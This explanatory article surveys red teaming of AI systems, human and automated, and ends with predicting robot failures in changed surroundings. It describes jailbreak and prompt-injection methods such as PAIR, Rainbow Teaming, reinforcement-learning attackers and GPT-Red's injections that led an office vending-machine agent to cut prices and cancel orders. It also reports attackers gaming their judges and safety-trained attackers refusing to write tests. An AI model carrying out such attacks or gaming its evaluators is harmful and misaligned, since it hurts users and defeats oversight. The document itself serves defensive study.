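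Expert teams can be narrow too. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that its red teamers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. According to the OECD, the testers for GPT-4o came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. That is an improvement, but there were about a hundred testers, so some languages may have had only one speaker.

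When OpenAI invited experts to join a standing red-teaming network in 2023, it did not require experience with AI and said the work might take as little as five to ten hours a year. These terms make it easier for a chemist or a lawyer to take part, but a member may have little time to learn how a new model behaves.

Developers also choose which version of the system to give red teamers. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing an early model without safeguards can reveal its basic capabilities, but the findings may be obsolete by release. Testing the finished product in public use gives the most realistic conditions, but by then users have already encountered the failures. Early access creates a small distribution shift because the testers and the eventual users interact with different systems.

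At DEF CON in 2023, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra filters. The data did not label responses by company. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the organisers' summary, mentions both as difficulties for the analysis. A successful attack might therefore reflect a clever participant or an unprotected model.

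The judges at the 2024 event initially misunderstood its only target. They expected a separate filter, WildGuard, to block harmful exchanges, but discovered while processing reports that the event's setup only prompted OLMo to answer again, with added instructions to refuse. This setup contributed to many of the reported failures.

### Briefing and probing

Anthropic's workers received a short list of example topics and fairly open instructions to make an AI assistant "behave badly". Each attack then went like this:

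1. The worker wrote a short description of the plan.
2. The worker talked with the assistant, usually for one to four turns, without knowing which of 12 model versions was answering.
3. At each turn the assistant gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Because a model's replies vary, this doubled the chances of catching a bad one.
4. The worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

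Most workers earned a fixed fee for every five conversations, so they could earn more by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, varying the group and the term's first letter. Reusing a template like this produces many attacks but very little new information. This is some direct evidence for Feffer and colleagues' worry that crowds return to easy failures, although Ganguli and colleagues don't say how many of the 38,961 attacks came from templates.

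Predefined challenges stop people from repeating a single trick, but participants still choose which ones to attempt. In 2023 they held 2,350 conversations trying to extract a hidden credit card number, 414 looking for behaviour that differed between languages, and 191 looking for inconsistent treatment of minority and majority groups. Difficulty, interest and the number of people who spoke a second language could all have contributed to these differences.

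The organisers of the 2024 event gave participants little direction and published deliberately sweeping claims about OLMo, including that it supported all common uses of a language model, so that participants could attack nearly anything. Most still attacked the content filter, which is what security people are used to doing. This suggests that open instructions won't broaden a search much if the participants all have the same habits.

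OpenAI gives red teamers open instructions when it wants to discover new risks and specifies the topics and threat models when it wants to test known ones. Programmatic access lets testers send many prompts, while the consumer product is closer to what users will encounter. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company combined red teaming on cybersecurity and biology with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners who used the model for ordinary work. Such users may run into natural shifts that an attacker would never think of creating.

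### Reporting and adjudication

A tester has to recognise a failure before reporting it. The 2023 participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them, so the judges never considered about 11,000. Most of those presumably contained no failure, but any failures the participants overlooked would be among them.

ITPro Today gave success rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for invented places and 45% for false legal information. These are shares of the conversations that testers chose to submit, not of all their attempts, so they also depend on the testers' judgement.

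The rules for evidence excluded other failures. For several kinds of misinformation, participants had to choose facts that a judge could verify on Wikipedia. This kept the judging manageable in a crowded hall, but it left out false statements about things like a small town's bus service or a local clinic, which people with local knowledge are well placed to catch.

In 2024, a participant's report had to establish that a flaw was important, well supported and contrary to OLMo's model card, which sets out the model's intended uses and limits. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) adds that participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. One harmful reply was no longer enough, because replies are partly random. The system also logged every prompt and reply, so participants could not report only the bad outputs.

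Many hackers were unused to this standard. A security engineer kept submitting jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and the judges kept rejecting them as isolated examples. During the first day they introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic failures. Many single jailbreaks followed, and by the end of the day they no longer qualified for the smaller prize. The early rejections and this change both annoyed the engineer, who still learned to build a systematic case and won $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments.

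Requiring failures to be repeatable makes sense if judges have limited time, but it can exclude rare failures. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which pays outsiders for reports, accepts reports of hidden instructions hijacking its agents only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker could repeat it until it worked.

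Even with a complete transcript, people often disagree about whether an attack worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 attacks from Anthropic's exercise on a five-point scale. Their agreement with each other and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

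The choice of judge also affected the main result. According to an automatic harmfulness score, larger models trained on human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

Some replies need an expert to judge them. A crowdworker may count bomb-making instructions as a success without knowing whether they would work. The 2024 panel could consult legal and other specialists, but McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel coped partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds. More varied hackers would have sent in more varied reports, which would have required more kinds of expertise to assess.

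At OpenAI, staff compare findings with the company's policies and, when no policy applies, decide whether to write one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. Members of OpenAI's tester network work under non-disclosure agreements. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes similar terms for outside organisations that assess the company's models, which need approval before they publish. The public therefore sees the findings after the company has reviewed them, and can't easily tell what the company left out.

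### What people bring to the search

People are thought to have four advantages in finding assumptions that fail when conditions change: they know languages and places, they know trades, they notice failures that nobody has defined, and they can pursue a conversation. The evidence is stronger for some of these advantages than for others.

Language has the best measurements. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has run two exercises to correct what the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) on the first one describes as a mostly Western focus in red teaming. In January 2026 more than 80 testers from institutes in 14 countries spent three hours trying to make simulated applications leak hidden text. They attempted the same seven challenges in English and in a language of their own country. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives these success rates, as shares of attempts:

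| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages (average of countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting gaps between languages or dialects | 48% | 59% |
| Using unusual text forms or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, politeness or custom | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as another task | 46% | 47% |

*SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (IMDA, 2026) describes a Cambodian example in which a successful attack took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. We therefore can't assume that safeguards that hold in English will hold in other languages. Weaknesses also varied among languages other than English, since Vietnamese prompts that worked on the Vietnamese applications were much less successful on applications in other regional languages.

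The comparison is imperfect because each country tested one of two underlying models, and people who saw the same puzzles twice may have improved with practice. It is also better evidence for testing in many languages than for needing native speakers to do it. A translation program could probably have produced the simple question in Khmer, and the attacks that drew most on local custom did worse in regional languages.

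These exercises provide good examples of professional knowledge helping red teamers, but no controlled comparison. One participant in the 2024 event, who had a background in policy research, noticed that OLMo's model card could be read as supporting legal advice. The model gave such advice readily, and some of it was false. The judges changed the model card to rule out this use, which may deter careful users but does not change the model. Most of the other hackers were focused on the filter. A non-lawyer might well have had the same idea, so the case is stronger evidence for including people with different interests than for including people with formal expertise.

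The best example of red teamers noticing a failure that nobody had defined in advance comes from GPT-4o. While testing its speech, outside red teamers found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI then built safeguards and an automatic test that checks whether the output departs from the approved voice. It had less reason to write such a test before someone noticed the imitation. The case is persuasive, but OpenAI selected it, and nobody can count the strange behaviours that testers heard and ignored.

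The evidence for red teaming through conversation is somewhat firmer. Anthropic had earlier found, using fixed prompts, that showing a model 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue made its output less toxic. When people attacked the models in conversation, the examples made no discernible difference. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial. Red teaming for distribution shift should reveal this kind of failure, in which a safeguard that appeared to work on one distribution of inputs doesn't help on another. But the people attacking the models also chose their own topics and picked the worse of two replies, so the extra turns may not explain the different result.

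The 2023 DEF CON conversations averaged 9.4 messages, from user and model combined. Role play, requests for stories and a confident tone were among the most successful strategies, and the organisers found them hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. They inferred that innocent users may push a model into false or biased answers just by mentioning their preferences. This inference is plausible and matters for natural distribution shift, but the participants were trying to cause failures, so observing people who weren't would test it better.

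### Cost and uneven skill

Anthropic's crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the total, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times higher. Expert campaigns take more organising, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that smaller organisations may be unable to run them at scale. They expect these campaigns to get harder, because testers will need to know more to break stronger models or recognise a dangerous answer.

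OpenAI still uses human testers alongside automated search. For a 2026 model, it used expert humans and external testers as well as more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search, according to its *GPT-5.6* safety documentation. It also reuses what people find. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on difficult requests that came partly from earlier human red teaming. Reusing requests takes less work than finding new ones, but an old request can only test for a failure that somebody has already thought of.

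Red teamers vary widely in skill. The winner in 2023 had 21 accepted submissions, while the average per participant was 1.2. In a later contest, only 217 of the 504 registrants solved any of the 11 challenges. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that 98.2% of active teams completed the introductory task and 34.1% completed the last. Only six of IMDA's invited testers solved every challenge in both languages, though all had attended a training session.

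Job titles are a poor guide to skill in red teaming. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, more than half of whom had under a year's experience of it. None of these exercises gave experts and novices the same target, time and instructions, so an organiser can't use them to work out how much extra coverage they would get by paying for experts. A large crowd can also miss types of attack. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that was missing from the crowd's dataset.

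### Harm to the testers

Red teamers may spend their days drawing out racist abuse or descriptions of violence. Anthropic warned its workers about this, let them avoid any topic they disliked and encouraged breaks. It reported that they generally enjoyed the task, but the detailed survey supporting this covers only people who *reviewed* attacks. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 responses, with an average of 0.31 for "upset" on a scale from 0 to 4. They were paid hourly, had a chat channel with the researchers and could skip unpleasant transcripts, and the survey was optional. The result is encouraging for reviewers working under those conditions, but it is weak evidence about attackers elsewhere.

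In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that attacking can be worse for testers than reviewing, because they have to play the wrongdoer and help create the disturbing material. They cite interviews in which red teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They also cite a survey of 188 content moderators, who do the related work of screening material that other people have posted. Of these moderators, 93.1% had moderate to severe distress.

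Abusing a chatbot can plausibly harm the tester. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew was artificial. The participants showed physical signs of stress, though less when the character communicated only by text. The interviews indicate that some red teamers are harmed. Neither the experiment nor the interviews show how common this is, and evidence from moderators who view thousands of images a day may not apply to someone who red-teams for ten hours a year.

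Better data may be hard to collect. Non-disclosure agreements often hide red teaming from outsiders, according to *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024), a workshop proposal.

Protecting testers can also limit what they test. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common subjects in a sample of attacks from Anthropic's red teaming, and workers may have avoided them because they were advised to stay within their own tolerance. Ahmad and colleagues worry particularly about testers from marginalised groups, who may be best able to recognise abuse of their group but also find it hardest to read. They recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support, and hope automated methods will reduce how much of this material people have to see.

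## How AI systems search for failures

Software can take over much of the writing and reading that wears human testers down. Nearly all automated methods repeat the same loop:

1. Propose a test.
2. Run it on the target.
3. Score the result, usually with another model as the judge.
4. Keep the test, revise it or discard it.
5. Repeat, using the scores to decide what to try next.

The test is usually a prompt, but it can also be an edited image of a robot's surroundings. The methods differ mainly in how much they use the scores.

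### Generating tests in bulk

The simplest kind of search makes little use of the scores while it runs. The best-known example is the Gopher exercise mentioned earlier, described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) prompted DeepMind's Gopher model to continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and sampled until they had 500,000 different questions. A chatbot built on Gopher answered them all, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

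The classifier judged only 2.3% of the questions themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. Bulk generation is therefore a reasonable way to find failures that an ordinary user might run into by accident. The team could also search for other failures, such as the chatbot giving out real phone numbers as its own, by writing a new prompt, which typically took a few minutes.

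If none of the tests fails, that is evidence only about questions like the ones tested, and real users will ask different ones.

### Refining one prompt, or keeping a hundred

A second approach uses the score after each attempt to improve a single prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). Someone supplies a request that the target should refuse, and an attacking model writes a prompt meant to get the target to answer it. If the judge scores the attempt as a failure, the attacking model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, then tries again.

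PAIR only needs to send prompts and read replies, so it works on models whose parameters are secret. It can succeed within twenty queries. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this is more than a 250-fold improvement over attacks such as GCG, which searches for strings of characters instead of readable prompts. But each run produces an attack for only one request, so people have to think of a new request for each attack they want.

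Evolutionary search keeps many prompts at once and uses each as raw material for others. In Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, the prompts sit in a grid, or archive, with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. In each round the program does the following:

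1. It picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style. The program drops the result if it is too close to the original.
3. The target answers the new prompt.
4. A judge compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

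Moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works for one subject may need only small changes to work for another. A version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that altered prompts only within their own cells both did worse.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against two Llama models and 98% worked against two other models, with GPT-4 judging which responses were unsafe. These rates cover only the 100 prompts that remained in the archive, so they aren't comparable with Perez and colleagues' 3.7%, which covers every question the attacker wrote.

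A full archive shows good coverage only of the categories people chose for its grid. Suppose the hospital from earlier built an archive of test messages, with symptoms along one side and tones of voice along the other. The search could fill every cell with messages from patients describing their own symptoms and never try one from a patient's worried daughter.

### Why an attacker repeats itself

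The fourth approach, reinforcement learning, changes the attacking model itself. Each time a test scores well, training makes the attacker more likely to write similar tests. A common way to set this up is to have the attacker $A$ maximise

$$J(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\big[S(x)+\lambda N(x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a test, $S(x)$ is 1 if the judge decides that the target failed and 0 otherwise, $N(x)$ measures how much the test differs from the attacker's other tests, and $\lambda$ sets how much that novelty is worth.

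To see what happens without the second term, suppose the attacker can write three kinds of urgent message that the hospital's assistant sometimes marks as routine. Let $s_k$ be the chance that a message of kind $k$ succeeds and $p_k$ the share of the attacker's tests that are of that kind. Define the novelty of a test as $1-p_k$, the chance that another of the attacker's tests is of a different kind. The attacker then maximises

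$$\sum_k p_k\big[s_k+\lambda(1-p_k)\big].$$

If $\lambda=0$, the best policy puts every test into the kind with the highest $s_k$. If $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the best policy makes $s_k+\tfrac12-p_k$ equal for all three kinds, which happens when $p_k=s_k$ because the chances in this example add up to 1.

| Kind of message | Chance of success | Success only: tests (failures found) | With novelty: tests (failures found) |
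|---|---|---|---|
| A relative writes for the patient | 60% | 1,000 (600) | 600 (360) |
| The symptom follows a long question about parking | 30% | 0 (0) | 300 (90) |
| The patient describes the symptom with a metaphor | 10% | 0 (0) | 100 (10) |
| Total | | 1,000 (600) | 1,000 (460) |

The first attacker has the higher success rate but is much less useful, because it finds the same failure 600 times, while the second finds all three failures.

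Perez and colleagues saw almost exactly this. When they trained Gopher as the attacker with reinforcement learning, the share of offensive replies from the chatbot rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The attacker had learned to ask the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which often worked. The training already included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, meant to stop the attacker from settling on one question. A stronger penalty kept more variety but lowered the success rate.

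*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) used exploration techniques from reinforcement learning to reward variety directly. The novelty term $N$ is hard to define. If it depends on wording, the hospital's attacker can keep earning the novelty reward by having the same worried relative mention a different pet in each message, even though the messages all test the same thing.

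### OpenAI's generated goals and rewards

OpenAI tried to deal with this by splitting the job in two (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*). A language model first produces a long list of goals for the attacker, either by brainstorming or by summarising the attempts in an existing collection of attacks. It also writes a criterion for each goal, which another model turns into a yes-or-no question about the target's reply. The attacker therefore has thousands of specific goals instead of a general instruction to cause offence.

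The second part trains an attacker to reach those goals in different ways. Different goals alone were not enough, because an attacker might ask about two unrelated crimes and dress up both requests as satirical articles. During training the attacker therefore writes five attacks in a row for the same goal and can see its earlier ones. From the second attack onwards, it earns a novelty reward:

$$N(x_t)=1-\max_{i<t}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x_i),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(x_t)\big).$$

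Here $\phi$ turns an attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and "sim" measures how alike two such lists are. The subscript means that the researchers first subtract the part that reflects the goal, which leaves mostly style. An attack scores well only if it differs from the *most* similar earlier one.

Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards instead of adding them, so an attacker can't make up for complete failure with novelty. They also penalize length because they found that attackers increased their apparent variety by adding arbitrary text.

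The method was tested on GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, success is the share of attacks that drew a reply judged unsafe by an automatic moderation tool, and a higher variety score means the attacks were less similar to each other.

| Attacker | Variety overall | Variety of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
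| Trained with the earlier curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Trained with generated goals and rewards | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, with several attempts and the style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method's success rate is 17 percentage points lower than the success-only attacker's, but its attacks are much more varied. Another figure in the paper makes this result less impressive. When the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its *assigned* goal, the attackers trained over several attempts succeeded about 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to set off the moderation tool, whatever their assigned goal. The table therefore shows variety in how the attacks were written, and much less in what they achieved.

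The method worked better for prompt injection, where there was no general-purpose moderation tool to use as a shortcut and success was measured only by the specific criterion. The attacker trained with the full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker. The researchers trained it to hide instructions in web pages and tested it on hiding them in the output of other software tools, so some of its skill carried over to a new setting.

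### Does variety last?

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) later examined how attacks lose variety. Tava alternated between training an attacker only for success and training the model it attacked. Over three runs of 24 updates, the spread of attacks written for the same request fell to 61–63% of its original level, while success against a fixed copy of the target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

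The decline wasn't immediate. In two of the runs variety first rose, to as high as 1.66 times its starting level, and no run met Tava's criterion for a clear loss at the checks after 8 and 16 updates. Someone who measured an attacker's variety after brief training could easily conclude that there was no problem. Tava measured variety on only 26 harmful requests and decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

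*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender delayed the narrowing of the attacker's range of ideas, but the difference had disappeared by the 24th iteration.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) uses a training method that aims to produce each test with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of concentrating on the best one. In the hospital example, if there were equally many possible messages of each kind, this would again give 600, 300 and 100 tests, without a separate novelty term. The researchers also trained an attacker to write in Turkish, which matters because safeguards can perform differently across languages.

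### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI has moved from chatbots to agents. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that by December 2025 OpenAI was using an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to look for prompt injections against its browser agent. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a much larger effort that uses self-play, in which the attacker and its targets learn together.

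Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe each round of training roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a task, such as making slides from a folder of files, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted something, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send private data elsewhere.
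3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack obeys the rules. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
5. The defender encounters the final attack in the middle of its task and continues from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it caused a valid failure. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack *and* finishing what the user asked for.
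7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender's reward needs both parts because a defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could learn to ignore every email and web page it was supposed to read. Similarly, without the rule about invalid attacks, GPT-Red could win by changing things that no real attacker would control, such as how the defender's search tool works.

The third step uses PAIR's idea within a reinforcement-learning loop. Wallace and colleagues tested this idea separately, without training the attacking model further. Given the same number of queries, the attacker solved more problems when it built on its earlier attempts than when it made independent ones, particularly as the number of queries grew. GPT-Red can also write small programs that assemble attacks, for example by filling in templates or combining several strategies.

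OpenAI trains GPT-Red against several defenders to keep it from exploiting one model's quirks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI built the scenarios by adapting tasks it already used to train ordinary abilities, so it can add more as its models learn new kinds of work.

The resulting attacker found successful attacks in far more scenarios than people did in a replica of an earlier contest, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. In a smaller test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, then used the attack it had developed on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new product and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack still worked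 after the shift from simulation to a live system, but this is a single case that OpenAI chose to publish.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), states that as defenders become more robust, the attacker has to find stronger and more diverse attacks. The pressure for stronger attacks follows fairly directly from the rewards, but greater diversity doesn't, because an attacker can respond to a better defence by moving from one narrow strategy to another. In the small experiments on defender updates, the updates only delayed the narrowing of attacks. A varied group of defenders and a wide range of scenarios may well make attacks more diverse at OpenAI's scale, but the success rates in the announcement can't establish that. Outsiders can't easily check, since OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to keep it away from attackers.

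### New goals in plain language

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA tried to build an attacking model that could test for many kinds of risk. The aim was to let an organiser describe a new risk to the model and get useful tests back, without training a new attacker each time.

The method starts with a sentence describing the goal. A large language model expands it into specific examples, suggests ways to disguise the request, and writes a marking scheme for the replies. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then writes attacks from these materials. During training, it scores 1 for a successful attack, 0 for an unsuccessful one, and −0.2 for output that contains no readable attack.

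The researchers trained the attacker on 15 goals, most of them involving abusive or sexual language. They then tested it on six new goals involving code or computer systems, such as getting a target to write malware or import software packages that don't exist. Training raised the average attack success rate from 34% to 85% on the original goals and from 20.9% to 29.4% on the new ones. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals.

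The attacker also faces a distribution shift, because it has to apply what it learned from insults to malware. Most of its improvement did not carry over. The gap between 85% and 29.4% somewhat overstates this loss, because a language model scored the familiar goals while fixed programs scored the new ones, and those programs can miss a success that takes an unexpected form. Still, success on some of the new goals peaked early in training while success on the familiar ones kept rising, which suggests the attacker was beginning to specialise.

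For some new goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training because the large model had changed the details of the goal while expanding it. The attacker was therefore attempting one goal while the program checked for another. Describing goals in plain language is convenient, but a person still has to read the expanded versions.

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a reward for variety. In some runs this produced an attacker that was more varied and more successful on new goals, but in others training collapsed and the attacker performed very poorly. Beutel and colleagues had also reported large differences between runs, so an organiser who uses such a reward should probably expect to train several attackers and discard some.

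### What bounds the search

A search can only reward failures that its goals and scenarios include, so someone has to think of a goal before the search can reward it. For example, CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, reports that OpenAI trained a GPT-Red-style attacker with the added requirement that the target copy the injected instruction into its own output, where other agents might read it. The attacker found injections that could spread through emails and files like a computer worm. OpenAI knew of no such attacks outside its training environments.

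The threat model has the same effect. GPT-Red is allowed to alter one tool's output or a few unimportant files, which is a sensible way to imitate an outsider who has planted something on a web page. But this doesn't test what an agent does when two web pages without malicious content contradict each other.

The scoring signal can also mislead the search. Beutel and colleagues warn that training may reward an attacker for finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. Their own attackers showed a mild version of this when they tended to satisfy the moderation tool while neglecting the assigned goal. Padmakumar and colleagues saw more of it in early experiments that used a single goal and a single program as the judge, and few clear cases once they used many goals with separate marking schemes. Samvelyan and colleagues had their judge compare two replies partly because a numerical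 score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher.

The attacker's training also affects which failures it finds. Perez and colleagues note that a biased model will write fewer tests about some groups and topics, which is one reason they generated so many. Generating more tests is a partial remedy at best if the attacker and the target learned from similar text, because the attacker is probably bad at exposing assumptions they share. A model trained on the hospital's old messages would rarely write as a patient's relative, for the same reason that the assistant handles such messages badly.

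### Attackers that refuse

Some attacking models refuse to write the tests, because developers train most language models to decline harmful requests, and an instruction to write a prompt that elicits self-harm advice can look like one. Beutel and colleagues therefore started from a model without such safeguards. For their experiment on repeated queries, Wallace and colleagues used an internal model trained only to be helpful. Outside testers usually can't access a company's internal models, but they can look for an openly available model with its safeguards removed.

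A model with safety training can still work as an attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately chose one, and reinforcement learning made it effective. Their reward scheme may have helped, since a refusal would normally contain no readable attack and so earn the lowest score. Tava also used an ordinary instruction-following model, told it that the work was an authorised safety evaluation, and discarded any message that opened with a stock refusal. Once training had begun, at most 2.9% of the attacker's messages failed this check or the limits on length.

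A filter like that catches open refusals but not evasive tests. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, one attacker asked for a short poem instead of a long copyrighted passage, and its request would have passed the filter. Whether the attacker was being cautious or had misunderstood, the target never faced the intended test.

An attacker's refusals to write tests can distort the results if nobody counts them. Suppose an organiser requests 1,000 tests about insults and 1,000 about self-harm, and the attacker writes all of the first group but only 100 of the second. If the target fails 5% of the tests in each group, the search will find 50 failures about insults and five about self-harm. A list of failures would make insults look like ten times the problem, even though the target fails at the same rate on both.

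A safety-trained attacker is most likely to refuse to write tests on many of the subjects that people find upsetting, so automated methods may spare people less of this material than Ahmad and colleagues hoped. Recording refusals by subject would at least show which tests were missing, but another model or a willing person would still have to write them.

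## How AI can predict a robot's failures in changed surroundings

A language model can try thousands of attacks on a chatbot in an afternoon. Testing a robot arm is much slower, because somebody has to change the lamps or the table, set out the objects, watch for accidents, and repeat the trial perhaps twenty times to get a usable success rate. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked whether software, using a method they named RoboART, could forecast a robot's failures in changed surroundings without running the robot there.

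The target is a policy, the program that turns camera images into movements. The policies in this study learned to grasp objects on a table from more than 3,000 demonstrations, which a motion planner carried out under fixed lighting and on the same pink mat.

It is hard to guess what such a policy has learned to rely on. Success fell from about 65% to about 10% when the table height changed by a few centimetres, but stayed roughly constant when a person stood closer than anyone had in training. One might have expected the reverse, since the demonstrations placed objects all over the table.

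### From an edited photograph to a forecast

RoboART makes its forecast in five steps:

1. People choose the factors to vary. This team chose twelve: red, green and blue lighting; a red, green and blue mat; a black bin, a white bin, a laptop and a candle; a person near the table; and a different table height.
2. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, alters ordinary photographs from the robot's cameras according to a written instruction. It makes four versions of each.
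3. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, checks whether any version shows the requested change and picks the best. If none does, the program discards that photograph.
4. A detector measures how unfamiliar each edited view is to the policy under test.
5. The share of views that are too unfamiliar becomes the predicted failure rate.

The detector works on the policy's internal representation of a view, a list of numbers from which the policy goes on to choose a movement. Write $\phi(o)$ for the representation of view $o$, and $N$ for a set of nominal views from training. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest nominal view:

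$$s(o)=\min_{o'\in N}\left[1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o')}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o')\rVert}\right].$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way. If a policy summarised each view in two numbers, nominal views of (4, 3) and (3, 4) would be 0.04 apart. An edited view at (0, 5) would be 0.4 from the first and 0.2 from the second, so its score would be 0.2, the distance to the nearer one. The real representations contained 512 numbers for one policy and more than 264,000 for the other, and the team averaged the distances to the nearest five or ten views.

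Using the policy's own representation makes the score specific to that policy. A bin at the edge of the mat changes many pixels, but a policy that has learned to ignore that part of the image should represent the scene in much the same way as before.

For a factor $f$ with a set of edited views $S_f$, the anomaly rate is the share of views that score above a threshold $\tau$, and the predicted success rate is whatever remains:

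$$\alpha_f=\frac{\left|\{o\in S_f: s(o)>\tau\}\right|}{|S_f|},\qquad \hat R_f=1-\alpha_f.$$

### What the threshold guarantees

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off using examples held out from training. With $n$ held-out nominal views and a nominal success rate of $R_{\text{nom}}$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)R_{\text{nom}}\rceil$-th smallest score.

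If the nominal success rate is 0.65 and there are 100 held-out views, then $101\times0.65=65.65$, which rounds up to 66, so the threshold is the 66th smallest score. If 90 of 100 edited views score above it, the anomaly rate is 0.90 and the predicted success rate is 0.10.

This procedure guarantees that the detector will flag a new nominal view with probability $35/101\approx0.347$, just under the policy's nominal failure rate of 0.35. The new view is equally likely to land in any of 101 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), and 35 of those places are above the threshold.

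The guarantee covers only nominal views, and it only makes the number of flagged views match the number of failures. The flagged views need not be the ones on which the robot fails. A detector that scored views at random would satisfy the same guarantee, and would then forecast about 65% success for every factor. *Predictive Red Teaming* therefore presents the link from anomaly to failure as a hypothesis, which the team had to test on the robot.

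A better statistical argument couldn't have removed the need for those trials. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, had used a very similar idea for classifiers. They set a threshold on the classifier's confidence so that the share of nominal examples below it matched the error rate on those examples. The share of examples from the new conditions that fell below the threshold was then their estimate of the new error rate. These estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But they proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift without further assumptions, because the same unlabelled inputs are compatible with different error rates. For example, a full tin of paint can look the same to the robot as an empty one.

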